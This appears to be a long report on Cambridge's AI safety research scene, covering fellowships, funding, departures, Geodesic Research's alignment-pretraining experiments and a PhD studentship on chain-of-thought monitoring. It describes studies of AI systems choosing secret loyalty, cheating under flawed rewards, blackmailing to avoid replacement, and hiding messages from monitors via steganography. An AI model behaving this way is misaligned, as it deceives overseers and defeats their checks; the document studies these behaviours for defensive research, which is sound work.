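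### A Cambridge programme in Oxford

In April 2026 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH, 2026) told Oxford mathematics students that the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS) week would take place in Oxford. But CAISH's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026), sent to computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana, gave the location as Cambridge. There were two possible weeks, so CAISH may have planned one in each city, or the Purdue notice may have been out of date.

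The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) also recruited at the University of Florida and among economics students at Columbia. It covered flights, visas, lodging and meals for the 2026 week. A year earlier, in its *MARS 3.0 Participant Application*, CAISH had offered at most about $500 towards a long flight and listed being based in Britain or Europe as a small advantage.

The mentors also come from many places. The Oxford and Purdue notices describe nine different projects and list no mentor with a post at the University of Cambridge. MARS's connection to Cambridge is mostly that its organisers work there. The Cambridge name probably still attracts applicants, some of whom may assume that the university runs the programme. For Cambridge students, the courses and term-time assistantships are much more local.

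### How ERA grew out of a student project

ERA began as the summer fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which started at the university in April 2021. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, Cambridge, founded the fellowship during the pandemic, according to the college's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). The 2022 round lasted ten weeks and was open to undergraduates. CERI expected about ten of the fellows to work on AI safety.

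In December 2022 the fellowship became a separate non-profit, the Existential Risk Alliance, and CERI became a student group again. One reader of the announcement thought dropping "Cambridge" from the name gave up prestige. Shiralkar, writing as nandini (2022), in *Announcing ERA*, replied that the new name allowed ERA to run programmes elsewhere. The fellowship kept "Cambridge" in its title and is still in the city.

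In 2023 ERA's fellows worked on biosecurity, climate change and nuclear weapons as well as AI. By 2025 ERA described its mission as reducing the chance of catastrophes caused by AI. It now takes fellows in technical safety, governance, and the technical side of governance, which includes ways to verify what developers claim about their systems.

The next round of the ERA fellowship starts on 18 January 2027. Fellows receive a £10,000 stipend for ten weeks, a mentor, a research manager and a desk, and anyone aged 18 or over can apply (ERA, *About the Fellowship*). In 2023, fellows were paid the equivalent of £31,200 a year, or £4,800 for eight weeks, though in-person fellows also got free accommodation (nandini, 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*).

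### What the departments contributed

Two of Krueger's PhD students mentored for ERA, Lauro Langosco in 2023 and Usman Anwar in 2024. Herbie Bradley, another Cambridge PhD student, helped run the 2022 fellowship and supervised projects through CAISH. CSER researchers mentored fellows in 2022, according to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022), and in 2023 ERA planned events with CSER and Krueger's lab.

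Even then, most mentors came from elsewhere. The ERA Fellowship lists 12 mentors for 2023, three of them based at Cambridge, and 16 for 2024, two of them based at Cambridge (Anwar and Lorenzo Pacchiardi of LCFI). That helps to explain why Krueger's departure disrupted the programmes so little. MARS ran in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, and a sixth round is planned for December 2026. ERA went from one fellowship a year to at least two.

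The Krueger AI Safety Lab's own training depended on Krueger. Its *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024* offered paid internships in technical and governance research, but these ended when the lab did. The student programmes can't award PhDs, so a fellow who wants to stay in Cambridge for several years of alignment research still needs an academic supervisor.

### What the figures can and can't show

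ERA's *Alumni outcomes* counts more than 200 fellows across its programmes and names 27 who work on the risks of advanced AI, including three at the UK AI Security Institute. ERA chose whom to list, so the total number of fellows in such work is unclear. For MARS, CAISH mentions papers at leading machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, but does not say how many.

In 2023 ERA estimated that about 80% of its alumni were still doing work relevant to existential risk and about 60% were researching it directly. The organisers based this estimate on personal contact and "rough googling", and said they had low confidence in it. Most alumni were still studying.

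Better data on alumni wouldn't be enough to measure ERA's effect, because ERA selects people who were likely to do well anyway. If 25 of 31 fellows end up in the field, the alumni page would look the same whether 22 of them or only nine would have got there without ERA. The fellowship would have added three people in the first case and 16 in the second.

ERA could use its own records to compare the applicants it accepted with those it interviewed and rejected. In 2023 it interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, so it could find out what happened to the other 49. The comparison would be useful but imperfect, because ERA passed some promising candidates on to other programmes and the people it rejected had lower scores on average.

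One 2023 fellow wrote that they very probably wouldn't have their current job without the ERA fellowship. This is evidence about one person, but ERA chose the testimonials. ERA said the alumni stories it published in 2023 were not meant as proof of impact, which it was evaluating separately in-house.

### Already convinced

CERI and two similar programmes, at Stanford and in Switzerland, surveyed their fellows in 2022. At the start of the programmes, fellows gave themselves on average about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. By the end, that figure hadn't measurably risen. Fellows also didn't feel more comfortable taking on a large research project, although they thought they had learned about as much as they would have in an academic internship.

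An average of 80% leaves little room for improvement, and the organisers could match only half of the final answers to answers given at the start. Still, the survey suggests that the programmes mostly helped people who had already made up their minds. CERI's organisers, who received more than 650 applications for about 24 places, accepted that they might have selected for such people. Committed people may still need contacts and a first project, and fellows rated networking among the most valuable parts of the programme.

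ERA also drew from a narrow pool of applicants, who had mostly heard of the fellowship through personal connections or the effective altruism community, as OscarD (2023) reported in *Hiring Retrospective*. ERA considered asking applicants what they would do if rejected, so that it could favour those without other good options, but decided against it because applicants would have a reason to understate their alternatives. CAISH's messages to economics and computer science departments in America are one way to reach people outside these networks.

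Applying also takes a lot of time. ERA told applicants in 2023 to spend no more than two hours on the form, but 17 successful applicants reported an average of 6.8. If all 631 applications took that long, they took about 4,300 hours in total, most of it spent by people who didn't get a place. The organisers called the two-hour limit a mistake. Shiralkar had defended the previous year's long form because several applicants said it taught them something about existential risk.

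### One main funder

Open Philanthropy has provided most of the funding for these programmes. The table uses two of its grant pages, *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024) and *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs*. The figures for ERA come from EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) and Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* and *ERA*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
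|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | By December 2023 | About $1,750,000 | General funding |
| ERA | 2024 | $767,585 | Summer fellowship |
| ERA | 2025 | $2,344,072 | Two fellowships and a conference |
| Meridian | September 2024 | $957,080 over three years | Events, programmes, office and salaries |
| CAISH | Undated | $209,765 | Events, programmes and salaries |

The total is about $6 million. ERA's share comes to roughly $24,000 for each of 200 fellows, though some of it paid for the conference and ERA may have had other income. In the example with 31 fellows, each additional person in the field would have cost about $250,000 if ERA added three and less than $50,000 if it added 16.

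If this funder changed its priorities, all three organisations could shrink at once. The funder might also influence what they work on. ERA narrowed its subject to AI at about the time it received a grant for a fellowship on AI risks, but either ERA or the funder could have led that change. ERA seems to have considered the risk of relying on this funder, since its *Join the Team*, from September 2025, listed fundraising experience as a useful skill in a programme manager, to help keep the programme going.

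### How much can anyone do in ten weeks?

At the advertised pace, the remote part of a MARS project takes each participant 64 to 150 hours, which is less than four weeks of full-time work. ERA fellows have more time, but in 2023 ERA rated the risk of too little research output as moderate.

Shiralkar answered that publication isn't the main aim. She told Trinity College that the fellowship was a place to build a community and help people become better researchers. ERA has since added two weeks to the fellowship, and it offers its best fellows funded positions of six months or more. In its call for the 2027 round, ERA cited OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems and suggested that the next two to three years could be critical, a period that would end before someone starting a PhD now had finished.

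Short programmes elsewhere have produced some of the research Cambridge is known for, such as the first experiments on goal misgeneralization and the probes for high-stakes conversations, but Krueger's group also helped with both projects. A team can get a promising result in ten weeks, but it may need someone with a longer post to turn that result into a finished paper. Cambridge has had fewer such people working on alignment since 2024.

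## Alignment pretraining and Geodesic Research

Geodesic Research, which started in Cambridge in July 2025, offers a few people long-term jobs in alignment research, which a ten-week fellowship can't. Its founders, Puria Radmard and Cameron Tice, came from parts of the university outside its alignment research. Radmard was doing a PhD in theoretical neuroscience, and Tice took an MPhil on automating research in computational psychiatry. Tice had also been a research manager at ERA. Kyle O'Brien, who leads the work on alignment pretraining, joined through ERA's fellowship after working at Microsoft and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models. ERA also connected Nathalie Kirch with the team, and Nathaniel Mitrani met Radmard at a CAISH talk.

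Before Geodesic existed, Radmard and Tice had project grants of $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute then provided about $500,000 worth of computing for the first quarter of 2026, according to a funding appeal by Geodesic Research. The appeal was for another $450,000 to cover six months of salaries, and part of that money would let Radmard pause the PhD. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, then made a larger grant in 2026. Geodesic is now separating from its fiscal sponsor, Meridian Impact.

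Besides funding Geodesic, the institute gives it access to Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,000 GH200 chips that serves research organisations across Britain. David Demitri Africa, who works at the institute, is Geodesic's research sponsor and helps design its experiments. Geodesic also has advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because it wants those companies to adopt its methods.

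### What a model reads about AI

Alignment pretraining means choosing some of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, to influence how the model later behaves. Most alignment research concerns post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

The idea comes from a worry about text on the web, which includes many novels, news stories and research papers about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down. A model trained on this text learns what an AI typically does in such stories, and may do the same when told that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

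The hypothesis depends on models applying statements they have read to their own behaviour. Geodesic's researchers cite the Cambridge experiments with reliable and unreliable tags as evidence that models can do this. The hypothesis also depends on the tendency surviving post-training, which is plausible if fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to what a model has already learned.

### Four models trained from scratch

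Tice, Radmard and colleagues published the first controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining*, in January 2026. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The UK AI Security Institute lists the study among its own alignment research.

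The first model was trained on ordinary data. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove nearly everything about AI, along with unflattering material about other intelligent non-humans. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. AI systems misbehaved in the third model's invented documents and behaved well in the fourth's.

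To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The team asked every question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

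The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with several thousand documents for each. The team wrote no documents about the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so those questions test whether the effect spreads. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Model's reading about AI | Questions the documents covered | Textbook questions |
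|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary data plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary data is hard to interpret. The model might prefer the bad action on some questions and the good one on others, or have little preference on most. The damage from extra stories of misbehaving AI was also small, and didn't spread to the textbook questions. The fall to 9% and 6% is much more convincing. It suggests that adding good examples works better than filtering out bad ones, perhaps because many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it won't take it. O'Brien has since pointed out that filtering was never a central recommendation of the study.

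### After post-training

All four models then had the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The effect therefore persisted through this kind of post-training. However, the safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and power. Post-training on examples about deception and power might have closed more of the gap.

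In one result that ran counter to the hypothesis, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. But when they added the same kind of stories only near the end of training, the harm lasted through post-training.

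The team got most of the benefit with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens by adding the good documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the models' main training. They also tried adding the documents in a short extra stage after midtraining. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on good documents throughout. A developer could therefore add this stage to an existing model instead of paying to train a new one.

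Average scores on seven tests fell by at most 4 percentage points, but some individual scores fell further. On a test of easy science questions, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% in the model trained on the documents throughout, but only to 83% in those trained on them late. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they couldn't tell how much of this was chance.

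### Does a good answer mean good conduct?

A model that picks the honest option from a list of two has shown that it can recognise what a well-behaved AI would do. An agent halfway through a long coding job has to notice without being given options that a shortcut would be dishonest, and then give up whatever the shortcut would have gained. The textbook questions don't test this either, because the same model wrote them and the other questions in the same format, with the same kind of temptation in the bad answer. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured propensities in simple scenarios, since models this small can't do agentic tasks. O'Brien says they chose the model size because of their budget.

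Their follow-up tests gave mixed results on how well the effect withstands further training. It survived fine-tuning on harmless material, but when they fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data, alignment pretraining did not stop the bad behaviour from spreading to unrelated subjects.

In March 2026 OpenAI ran the test that Geodesic couldn't run. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither set. It then put all three through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

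The three models ranked in the expected order on Geodesic's multiple-choice questions, though with smaller differences than in the original study, but not on conversations. There, the two models trained on the documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained without them. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did best on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in agentic tests, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

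Scores on nearly all the conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning for all three copies, and this had more effect than the documents did. Some difference also remained on the multiple-choice questions, so the results don't clearly show that reinforcement learning erased the good influence. The documents probably taught the model something fairly specific to situations like those they described, which further training outweighed everywhere else. OpenAI suspects that reading about alignment failures of any kind makes the subject more prominent to a model, which could explain why both sets of documents sometimes helped. It also notes that it tried only one kind of document, and perhaps too few of them.

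In its funding appeal, Geodesic had named two ways the project could fail. One was that the results wouldn't carry over to larger models and more realistic tests, and the results from these particular documents mostly failed to do so.

### The 2026 plan

Geodesic Research now accepts that alignment pretraining isn't enough on its own, and has moved away from training models from scratch. It now changes the midtraining and early fine-tuning of large open models, mainly a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Companies had advised that a change to midtraining would be easier for them to adopt. Geodesic is also starting to put differently trained models through reinforcement learning with flawed rewards, to see which resist.

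The plan assumes that a model's starting point affects what it learns from reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives a simple reason why it might. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each update pushes a strategy up or down in proportion to

(how often the model tries it) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose honest work gets an average reward of 0.8, because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always gets 1. A model that works honestly 40% of the time, cheats 5% of the time and otherwise gets 0 has an average reward of 0.37. The push towards honest work is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.37), or about 0.17, and the push towards cheating is 0.05 × (1 − 0.37), or about 0.03, so training strengthens honest work more even though cheating gets a higher reward.

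The advantage doesn't last. Once the model works honestly 95% of the time and cheats the other 5%, its average reward is 0.81. Honest work now earns slightly less than that, so training makes the model cheat more often. With enough training, this model always ends up cheating. A good start delays this, and developers could use the time to fix the reward.

The case for a good starting point is stronger when two motives earn the same reward. A model might complete its tasks to help or to get a high score, and nobody could tell which during training. As in the CoinRun problem, the reward doesn't distinguish between the motives, so in the toy model whichever one starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. Geodesic says this does not prove that language models behave the same way.

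The first large experiment under the new approach had mixed results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token that stood for a quarantine mode. They midtrained a model on text describing how AI systems may misbehave in this mode but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, always with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. They hoped that the model would then drop the bad behaviour but keep harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German.

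The midtraining partly worked. The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no midtraining. Misbehaviour on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%, and the harmless habits carried over. But a method that needs much less compute, telling the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, did better on dangerous advice and about as well on the rest. Dangerous advice also rose back to 51% when the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary English, without the special token. More midtraining data helped only up to a point, and the midtraining didn't work reliably on a smaller model.

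Other kinds of midtraining may do better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, trained models on documents discussing the specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. They report that this substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. This result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's, because the method prepares a model for alignment training, which OpenAI's experiment deliberately left out.

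### Could a university group have done this?

Each of the four models took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. A student in Krueger's group, with CBL's two GPUs per student, would have needed almost 14 months to train one, even if those GPUs had been as fast as H100s. At $2 an hour, a run costs about $40,000, so the group's grants could have paid for several. But Krueger had seven students with separate projects, and spending that much on one project would have been hard to justify. Geodesic can put nearly all its staff and computing into one question. Its access to Isambard doesn't depend on its independence, though, since a university group with the same backing could also use the machine.

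Geodesic also works quickly. It published its main result about six months after it started and changed direction within months of OpenAI's replication, which would be hard for a student halfway through a thesis. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, encourages this pace. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes faster decisions and urges grantees to consider bigger budgets for computing and salaries. The drawback is that Geodesic depends on a few large supporters and, in smaller ways, on companies. For example, O'Brien found that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable flag some work on making training runs more efficient, so the team has to use a weaker model for those tasks.

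Geodesic publishes its work much as a good university group would. It released its models, documents and test questions, and OpenAI couldn't have repeated the experiment as directly without them. It has also published failures, which it can do because it has no product to protect. It has less freedom in choosing topics, because its plan depends on companies adopting its methods.

The biggest difference is in training new researchers, Krueger's main reason for working at a university. Geodesic can't award a PhD, and its 2026 advertisement asked for people who already had significant experience in engineering and research. It said in its funding appeal that it was short of staff rather than computing, so it needs others to keep training researchers.

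## Who left, where they went and what alignment work remains

Cambridge lost its main supervisor of alignment PhDs when Krueger moved to Montreal in 2024. Other researchers left for companies or government, and a few others came to Cambridge. The table lists the moves with clear dates.

| Date | Person | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Neil Lawrence | From Amazon to the DeepMind professorship in Computer Science |
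| April 2023 | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Paused a PhD under Krueger and Ferenc Huszár to join the British government's technology department |
| By September 2023 | David Krueger | Began about six months' work for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, while still employed at Cambridge |
| 2024 | Ross Anderson | Died |
| 2024 | David Krueger | To the University of Montreal and Mila |
| August 2024 | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Left the civil service |
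| 2025 | David Krueger | Founded Evitable, a campaigning non-profit, while staying a professor in Montreal |
| February 2026 | Miri Zilka | Began a joint post in Engineering and LCFI |
| May 2026 | Henry Shevlin | To Google DeepMind, keeping a part-time role at LCFI |

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in September 2023 that Krueger would help plan its research before the AI safety summit that November. By February 2024 he was going back to "academia and advocacy", according to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024).

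Shevlin's title at Google DeepMind is "Philosopher", and the job covers machine consciousness, people's relationships with AI and preparation for artificial general intelligence. He will continue to teach and do research at LCFI, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

Three more people moved to industry. Albanie, a former assistant professor at Cambridge, works on scalable oversight at Google DeepMind. Zoubin Ghahramani went to Uber and later to Google, but the Machine Learning Group still counts him as a researcher. Shumailov went to Oxford and then Google DeepMind, and is now building a company to secure AI. He gives a Cambridge email address for enquiries, and he and Mullins published the defence for computer-use agents in 2026.

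Among Krueger's students, Rajkumar went into government before completing the PhD. Anwar is in the final year of a PhD in CBL, still supervised by Krueger, and invites suggestions for what to do next. Krasheninnikov lists both Krueger and Richard Turner as supervisors.

### The reasons people have given

Krueger has explained why he started Evitable. In *AI is not inevitable* he wrote that the barriers to stopping the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "are political, not technical". He wants governments to agree to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks countries could enforce this because the industry depends on a few suppliers, huge investments and government support. He compares it to controlling nuclear weapons, with the advantage that nobody has built superintelligence yet.

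One reader replied that rules would do more harm than good if they weakened the smaller developers first and left the strongest racing. That seems right as a warning about partial measures, though a ban on the chips would hit the biggest users hardest.

In a funding appeal, Evitable argued that most current safety research probably won't be enough if alignment is hard. It planned to build media coverage and coalitions during 2026 and to make the American midterm elections something like a referendum on frontier AI. At the time it was self-funded, and private donors had tentatively promised about $40,000. Evitable listed political polarisation and damage to the AI safety community's reputation among the harms it might cause.

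This reason concerns influence, and it fits what Krueger said when he took the Cambridge job, that technical research probably wouldn't be decisive. It explains why he started a campaign but not why he changed universities. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) lists him as both Evitable's chief executive and a Montreal professor, so he didn't have to give up academic work to campaign.

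The dates don't show that Krueger left for research funding, though it is a possible motive. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post meant to bring leading AI researchers to Canada or keep them there. The chairs come with stable funding for research and for training students, according to Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. However, CIFAR, which awards the chairs, dates his appointment to 2025, the year after he moved. CBL already had a shortage of GPUs when he chose Cambridge, so that doesn't explain the timing of his departure either.

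The best evidence on pay is about the field in general. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce had trouble persuading leading researchers to join the government, which it blamed on their rapidly rising salaries, the prestige of the leading AI companies and how much people learn there. Universities face the same competition, but that doesn't show what motivated Albanie or Shumailov. There is also no good evidence for attributing any particular move to family or immigration.

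Lawrence said in the University of Cambridge announcement that he was coming because he was excited by the university's expertise "in all aspects of systems and data". Such announcements tend to be complimentary, but he did give up a job as Amazon's director of machine learning in the city.

### Did the departures drain Cambridge?

The number of people who leave a university group is a bad measure of brain drain, because most members are supposed to leave, and a student who graduates and gets a good job elsewhere is a success for the group. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group lists 109 former members. By its descriptions, 17 are at Google DeepMind and more than 40 are at universities or research institutes. Some entries are years out of date, and one of the former members, Huszár, works in another Cambridge department.

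When a supervisor leaves, a department can also lose the students he would have recruited. Krueger had taken on seven PhD students by January 2023, less than two years after he arrived. If he had stayed and kept recruiting at a similar rate, he might have taken on another five to ten across the autumns of 2024, 2025 and 2026. That is a rough guess, since a lack of money or office space might have stopped him sooner. He can train students in Montreal instead, so the field may have lost very little, but Cambridge lost nearly all of these potential students unless other supervisors there took on people who wanted to work on alignment.

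Former members have had considerable influence elsewhere. Rajkumar is the clearest case, and his work in government probably achieved more than a PhD thesis would have. When Hogarth arrived at the technology department in June 2023, Rajkumar was its only researcher with experience of frontier AI. He later co-founded the AI Security Institute and helped create the first AI Safety Summit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers. When Rajkumar left, the prime minister's representative for the summit said few people deserved more credit for the government's progress on AI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), though colleagues tend to be generous on such occasions.

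Some of that influence has benefited Cambridge. Rajkumar also worked on the AI Research Resource, the government's programme to provide computers for researchers. Its machines include DAWN, in Cambridge, and Isambard, the Bristol supercomputer that Geodesic Research uses to train its models.

Other former members moved into safety from the Bayesian side of the lab. Yarin Gal, who developed Monte Carlo dropout with Ghahramani, became a research director of the AI Security Institute while keeping his post at Oxford. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote a PhD on Bayesian neural networks under Carl Rasmussen, then worked on interpretability at Redwood Research and on the goals trained networks learn at FAR.AI, another safety organisation, according to FAR.AI's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*. He also co-wrote the study of planning in Sokoban with Bush, Chung, Anwar and Krueger.

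Krueger kept working with his Cambridge students after he moved. He published with Krasheninnikov and Turner on training order in 2025, and with Anwar on steganography, which is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text, in 2026. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues define steganography by its effects, so if a text helps its intended reader with a task much more than it helps an outside monitor, it probably carries something the monitor can't see.

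Co-authorship is limited evidence because these students all enrolled before Krueger left. Once they graduate, his papers will no longer have Cambridge co-authors unless someone there starts new projects with him.

Joint supervision withstood the loss of a supervisor better in Computer Science than in Engineering. Khachaturov, whom Anderson and Mullins supervised together, has completed a PhD on the security of machine learning. The research covered physical attacks on image classifiers, spoken jailbreaks and data poisoning, and found that larger language models can be more susceptible to harmful behaviour from poisoned data. Anderson's death was a severe loss to the group, but Mullins could continue its work. Engineering had no supervisor besides Krueger whose main subject was alignment.

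The field's main survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose contributors came from more than 30 countries. Tiancheng Hu was the only Cambridge researcher in its writing group, according to the University of Cambridge's *MMLL PhD student contributes to International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hu is a PhD student in computation, cognition and language, outside both Engineering and Computer Science, and worked on the section about what AI systems can do. The makeup of one writing group is a noisy measure and doesn't support strong conclusions.

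So "drained" is roughly accurate for Cambridge's supply of specialist supervisors for new alignment students, but too strong for machine learning there as a whole.

### A studentship on what models write down

The clearest sign of new alignment research in Engineering is a single PhD place. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026), published in May and funded by Coefficient Giving, covers fees and living costs for a student from any country. Applications for an October start closed only two weeks after the advert appeared, and those for a January start closed on 30 July, so the student may not begin until January 2027.

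The subject is whether a language model's chain of thought accurately reflects how it reaches an answer. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is useless if the written reasoning differs from the reasoning the model actually uses, or is written in a code. The student will spend the first 18 months on one of two projects.

The first project tests whether the words mean what they appear to mean:

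1. Let the model write its reasoning for a set of problems and record its answers.
2. Change the wording of the reasoning but keep the meaning, for example by having another model paraphrase it.
3. Make the first model answer from the changed version.
4. Compare its performance with the original. If it drops, look for the cause, perhaps by examining the model's internals.

If a model gets 80% of the problems right normally and 55% after paraphrasing, something in the exact wording was helping it. It may have been using a secret code or, as the advert also suggests, "prompt hacking itself", which presumably means writing phrases that happen to improve its performance.

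The paraphrase may also simply have introduced mistakes. One way to check, based on Anwar and colleagues' idea about steganography, is to give both versions to a different model. If that model does equally well with either, the paraphrase probably kept the ordinary meaning and lost information useful only to the model that wrote the original.

A model that passes the test could still be misleading. If it has settled on an answer before it writes anything, the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, so paraphrasing it won't make the answer worse. A code might also survive paraphrasing if it depends on which examples the model mentions, or their order, instead of on the words.

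The second project would train models to reason more openly. A person, or a language model standing in for one, reads the chain of thought and predicts the model's answer, as well as what the model would have answered if the question had been different. The share of correct predictions measures how transparent the reasoning is, and the student can use it as a reward in training.

The questions about altered cases are the main test of whether a model's stated reasoning led to its answer. Suppose a language model ranks the hospital's patients and writes that one comes first because of a temperature of 40°C. The predictor expects that patient to drop down the list if the temperature is 37°C. If the model actually based its ranking on the ambulance, the patient stays at the top, the prediction fails and the model loses reward. Without such questions, a model could earn full reward by stating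 its answer in the last line of its reasoning, regardless of how it reached that answer.

The obvious danger is reward hacking, since the model could learn to write reasoning that merely satisfies the predictor. In another 2026 paper, Anwar and four co-authors propose a training objective to keep reasoning readable despite the pressure to satisfy the predictor. They distinguish between a monitor failing because it can't interpret the reasoning and failing because it understands the reasoning but still misjudges the output.

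The work is timely because some newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor, but it could become outdated quickly. A student who starts in January 2027 will finish around 2030, and by then leading models may do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. The student can change direction after 18 months, but only if both the supervisor and Coefficient Giving agree. Giving the funder this say can keep the work relevant, but it also takes away some of the freedom that Krueger thought was a reason to work at a university.

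The advert doesn't name the supervisor, which is odd in a subject where the supervisor matters so much. It is therefore unclear whether the place is with an established group or with someone new to alignment.

### Who is there in 2026

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge* counts about 40 researchers in the group and lists eight of its senior members: Ghahramani, Rasmussen, Turner, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Adrian Weller, Hong Ge, Zilka and Ayush Tewari. Weller and Zilka work mainly on trustworthy machine learning, and none of the eight works mainly on alignment. The group does not restrict PhD topics, so a student could propose an alignment project and try to persuade one of them to supervise it.

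Engineering has also appointed Alessandro Abate to its Professorship of Control Engineering. Control engineers study how to keep a machine, such as an aircraft, within safe limits as conditions change. Abate says in the University of Cambridge's *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering* that he wants to work on AI safety, from scientific questions to governance, and the chair is meant to start a new research initiative. The appointment could matter more than the studentship, because a professor can recruit students for decades. But control theory needs a precise definition of "safe", and finding one is often the hard part of alignment.

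Bhatt has also returned. After a PhD with Weller, he worked at the Turing Institute and New York University, and he is now an assistant professor at CHIA. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced him as one of six new faculty members across its three centres, part of a wider expansion in the study of AI and society.

In Computer Science, several of Mateja Jamnik's students now study language models. The University of Cambridge page *Mateja Jamnik* lists projects on explaining large language models, steering their reasoning and training agents to learn from experience. Research on steering a model's reasoning is close to the concerns of the new studentship, whatever the department calls the work.

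Students also move into safety from other subjects before they have a post in the field. Edward Young, whose engineering PhD is on models of brain function, is doing so, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Edward Young*. Young gave a lecture series in the department with CAISH on how language models work, how to make them safer and where those methods fall short.

### Computers in Cambridge, laboratories elsewhere

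Computing is the one resource that has clearly improved. In January 2026, the British government announced that it was spending £36 million to upgrade DAWN, which should make two GPUs per student less of a handicap for anyone who can get time on the machine. However, the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* presents the upgrade as a help to health care and environmental modelling, and safety researchers will have to compete with other users for access.

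The £36 million for a faster computer would cover about 600 years of salary for an assistant professor at the top of the advertised scale (£59,139 a year), before other costs. The comparison is slightly unfair, because governments don't normally fund equipment and salaries from the same budget, but Cambridge's shortage in alignment is now mostly of PhD supervisors, which a faster computer wouldn't fix.

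The DAWN money is part of a larger programme, in which UK Research and Innovation has set aside £1.6 billion for AI over the four years to 2030. One of its six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI". Weller, Zilka, Bhatt and Jamnik could all apply under that heading without changing their research, but someone who wanted to study goal misgeneralization would have to argue harder that the work fits.

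*Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports that the government gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London in June 2026. The government had accepted that it couldn't match the big technology companies' money and computing power, so it favoured more grassroots work. Cambridge has the upgraded machine but received none of this £60 million.

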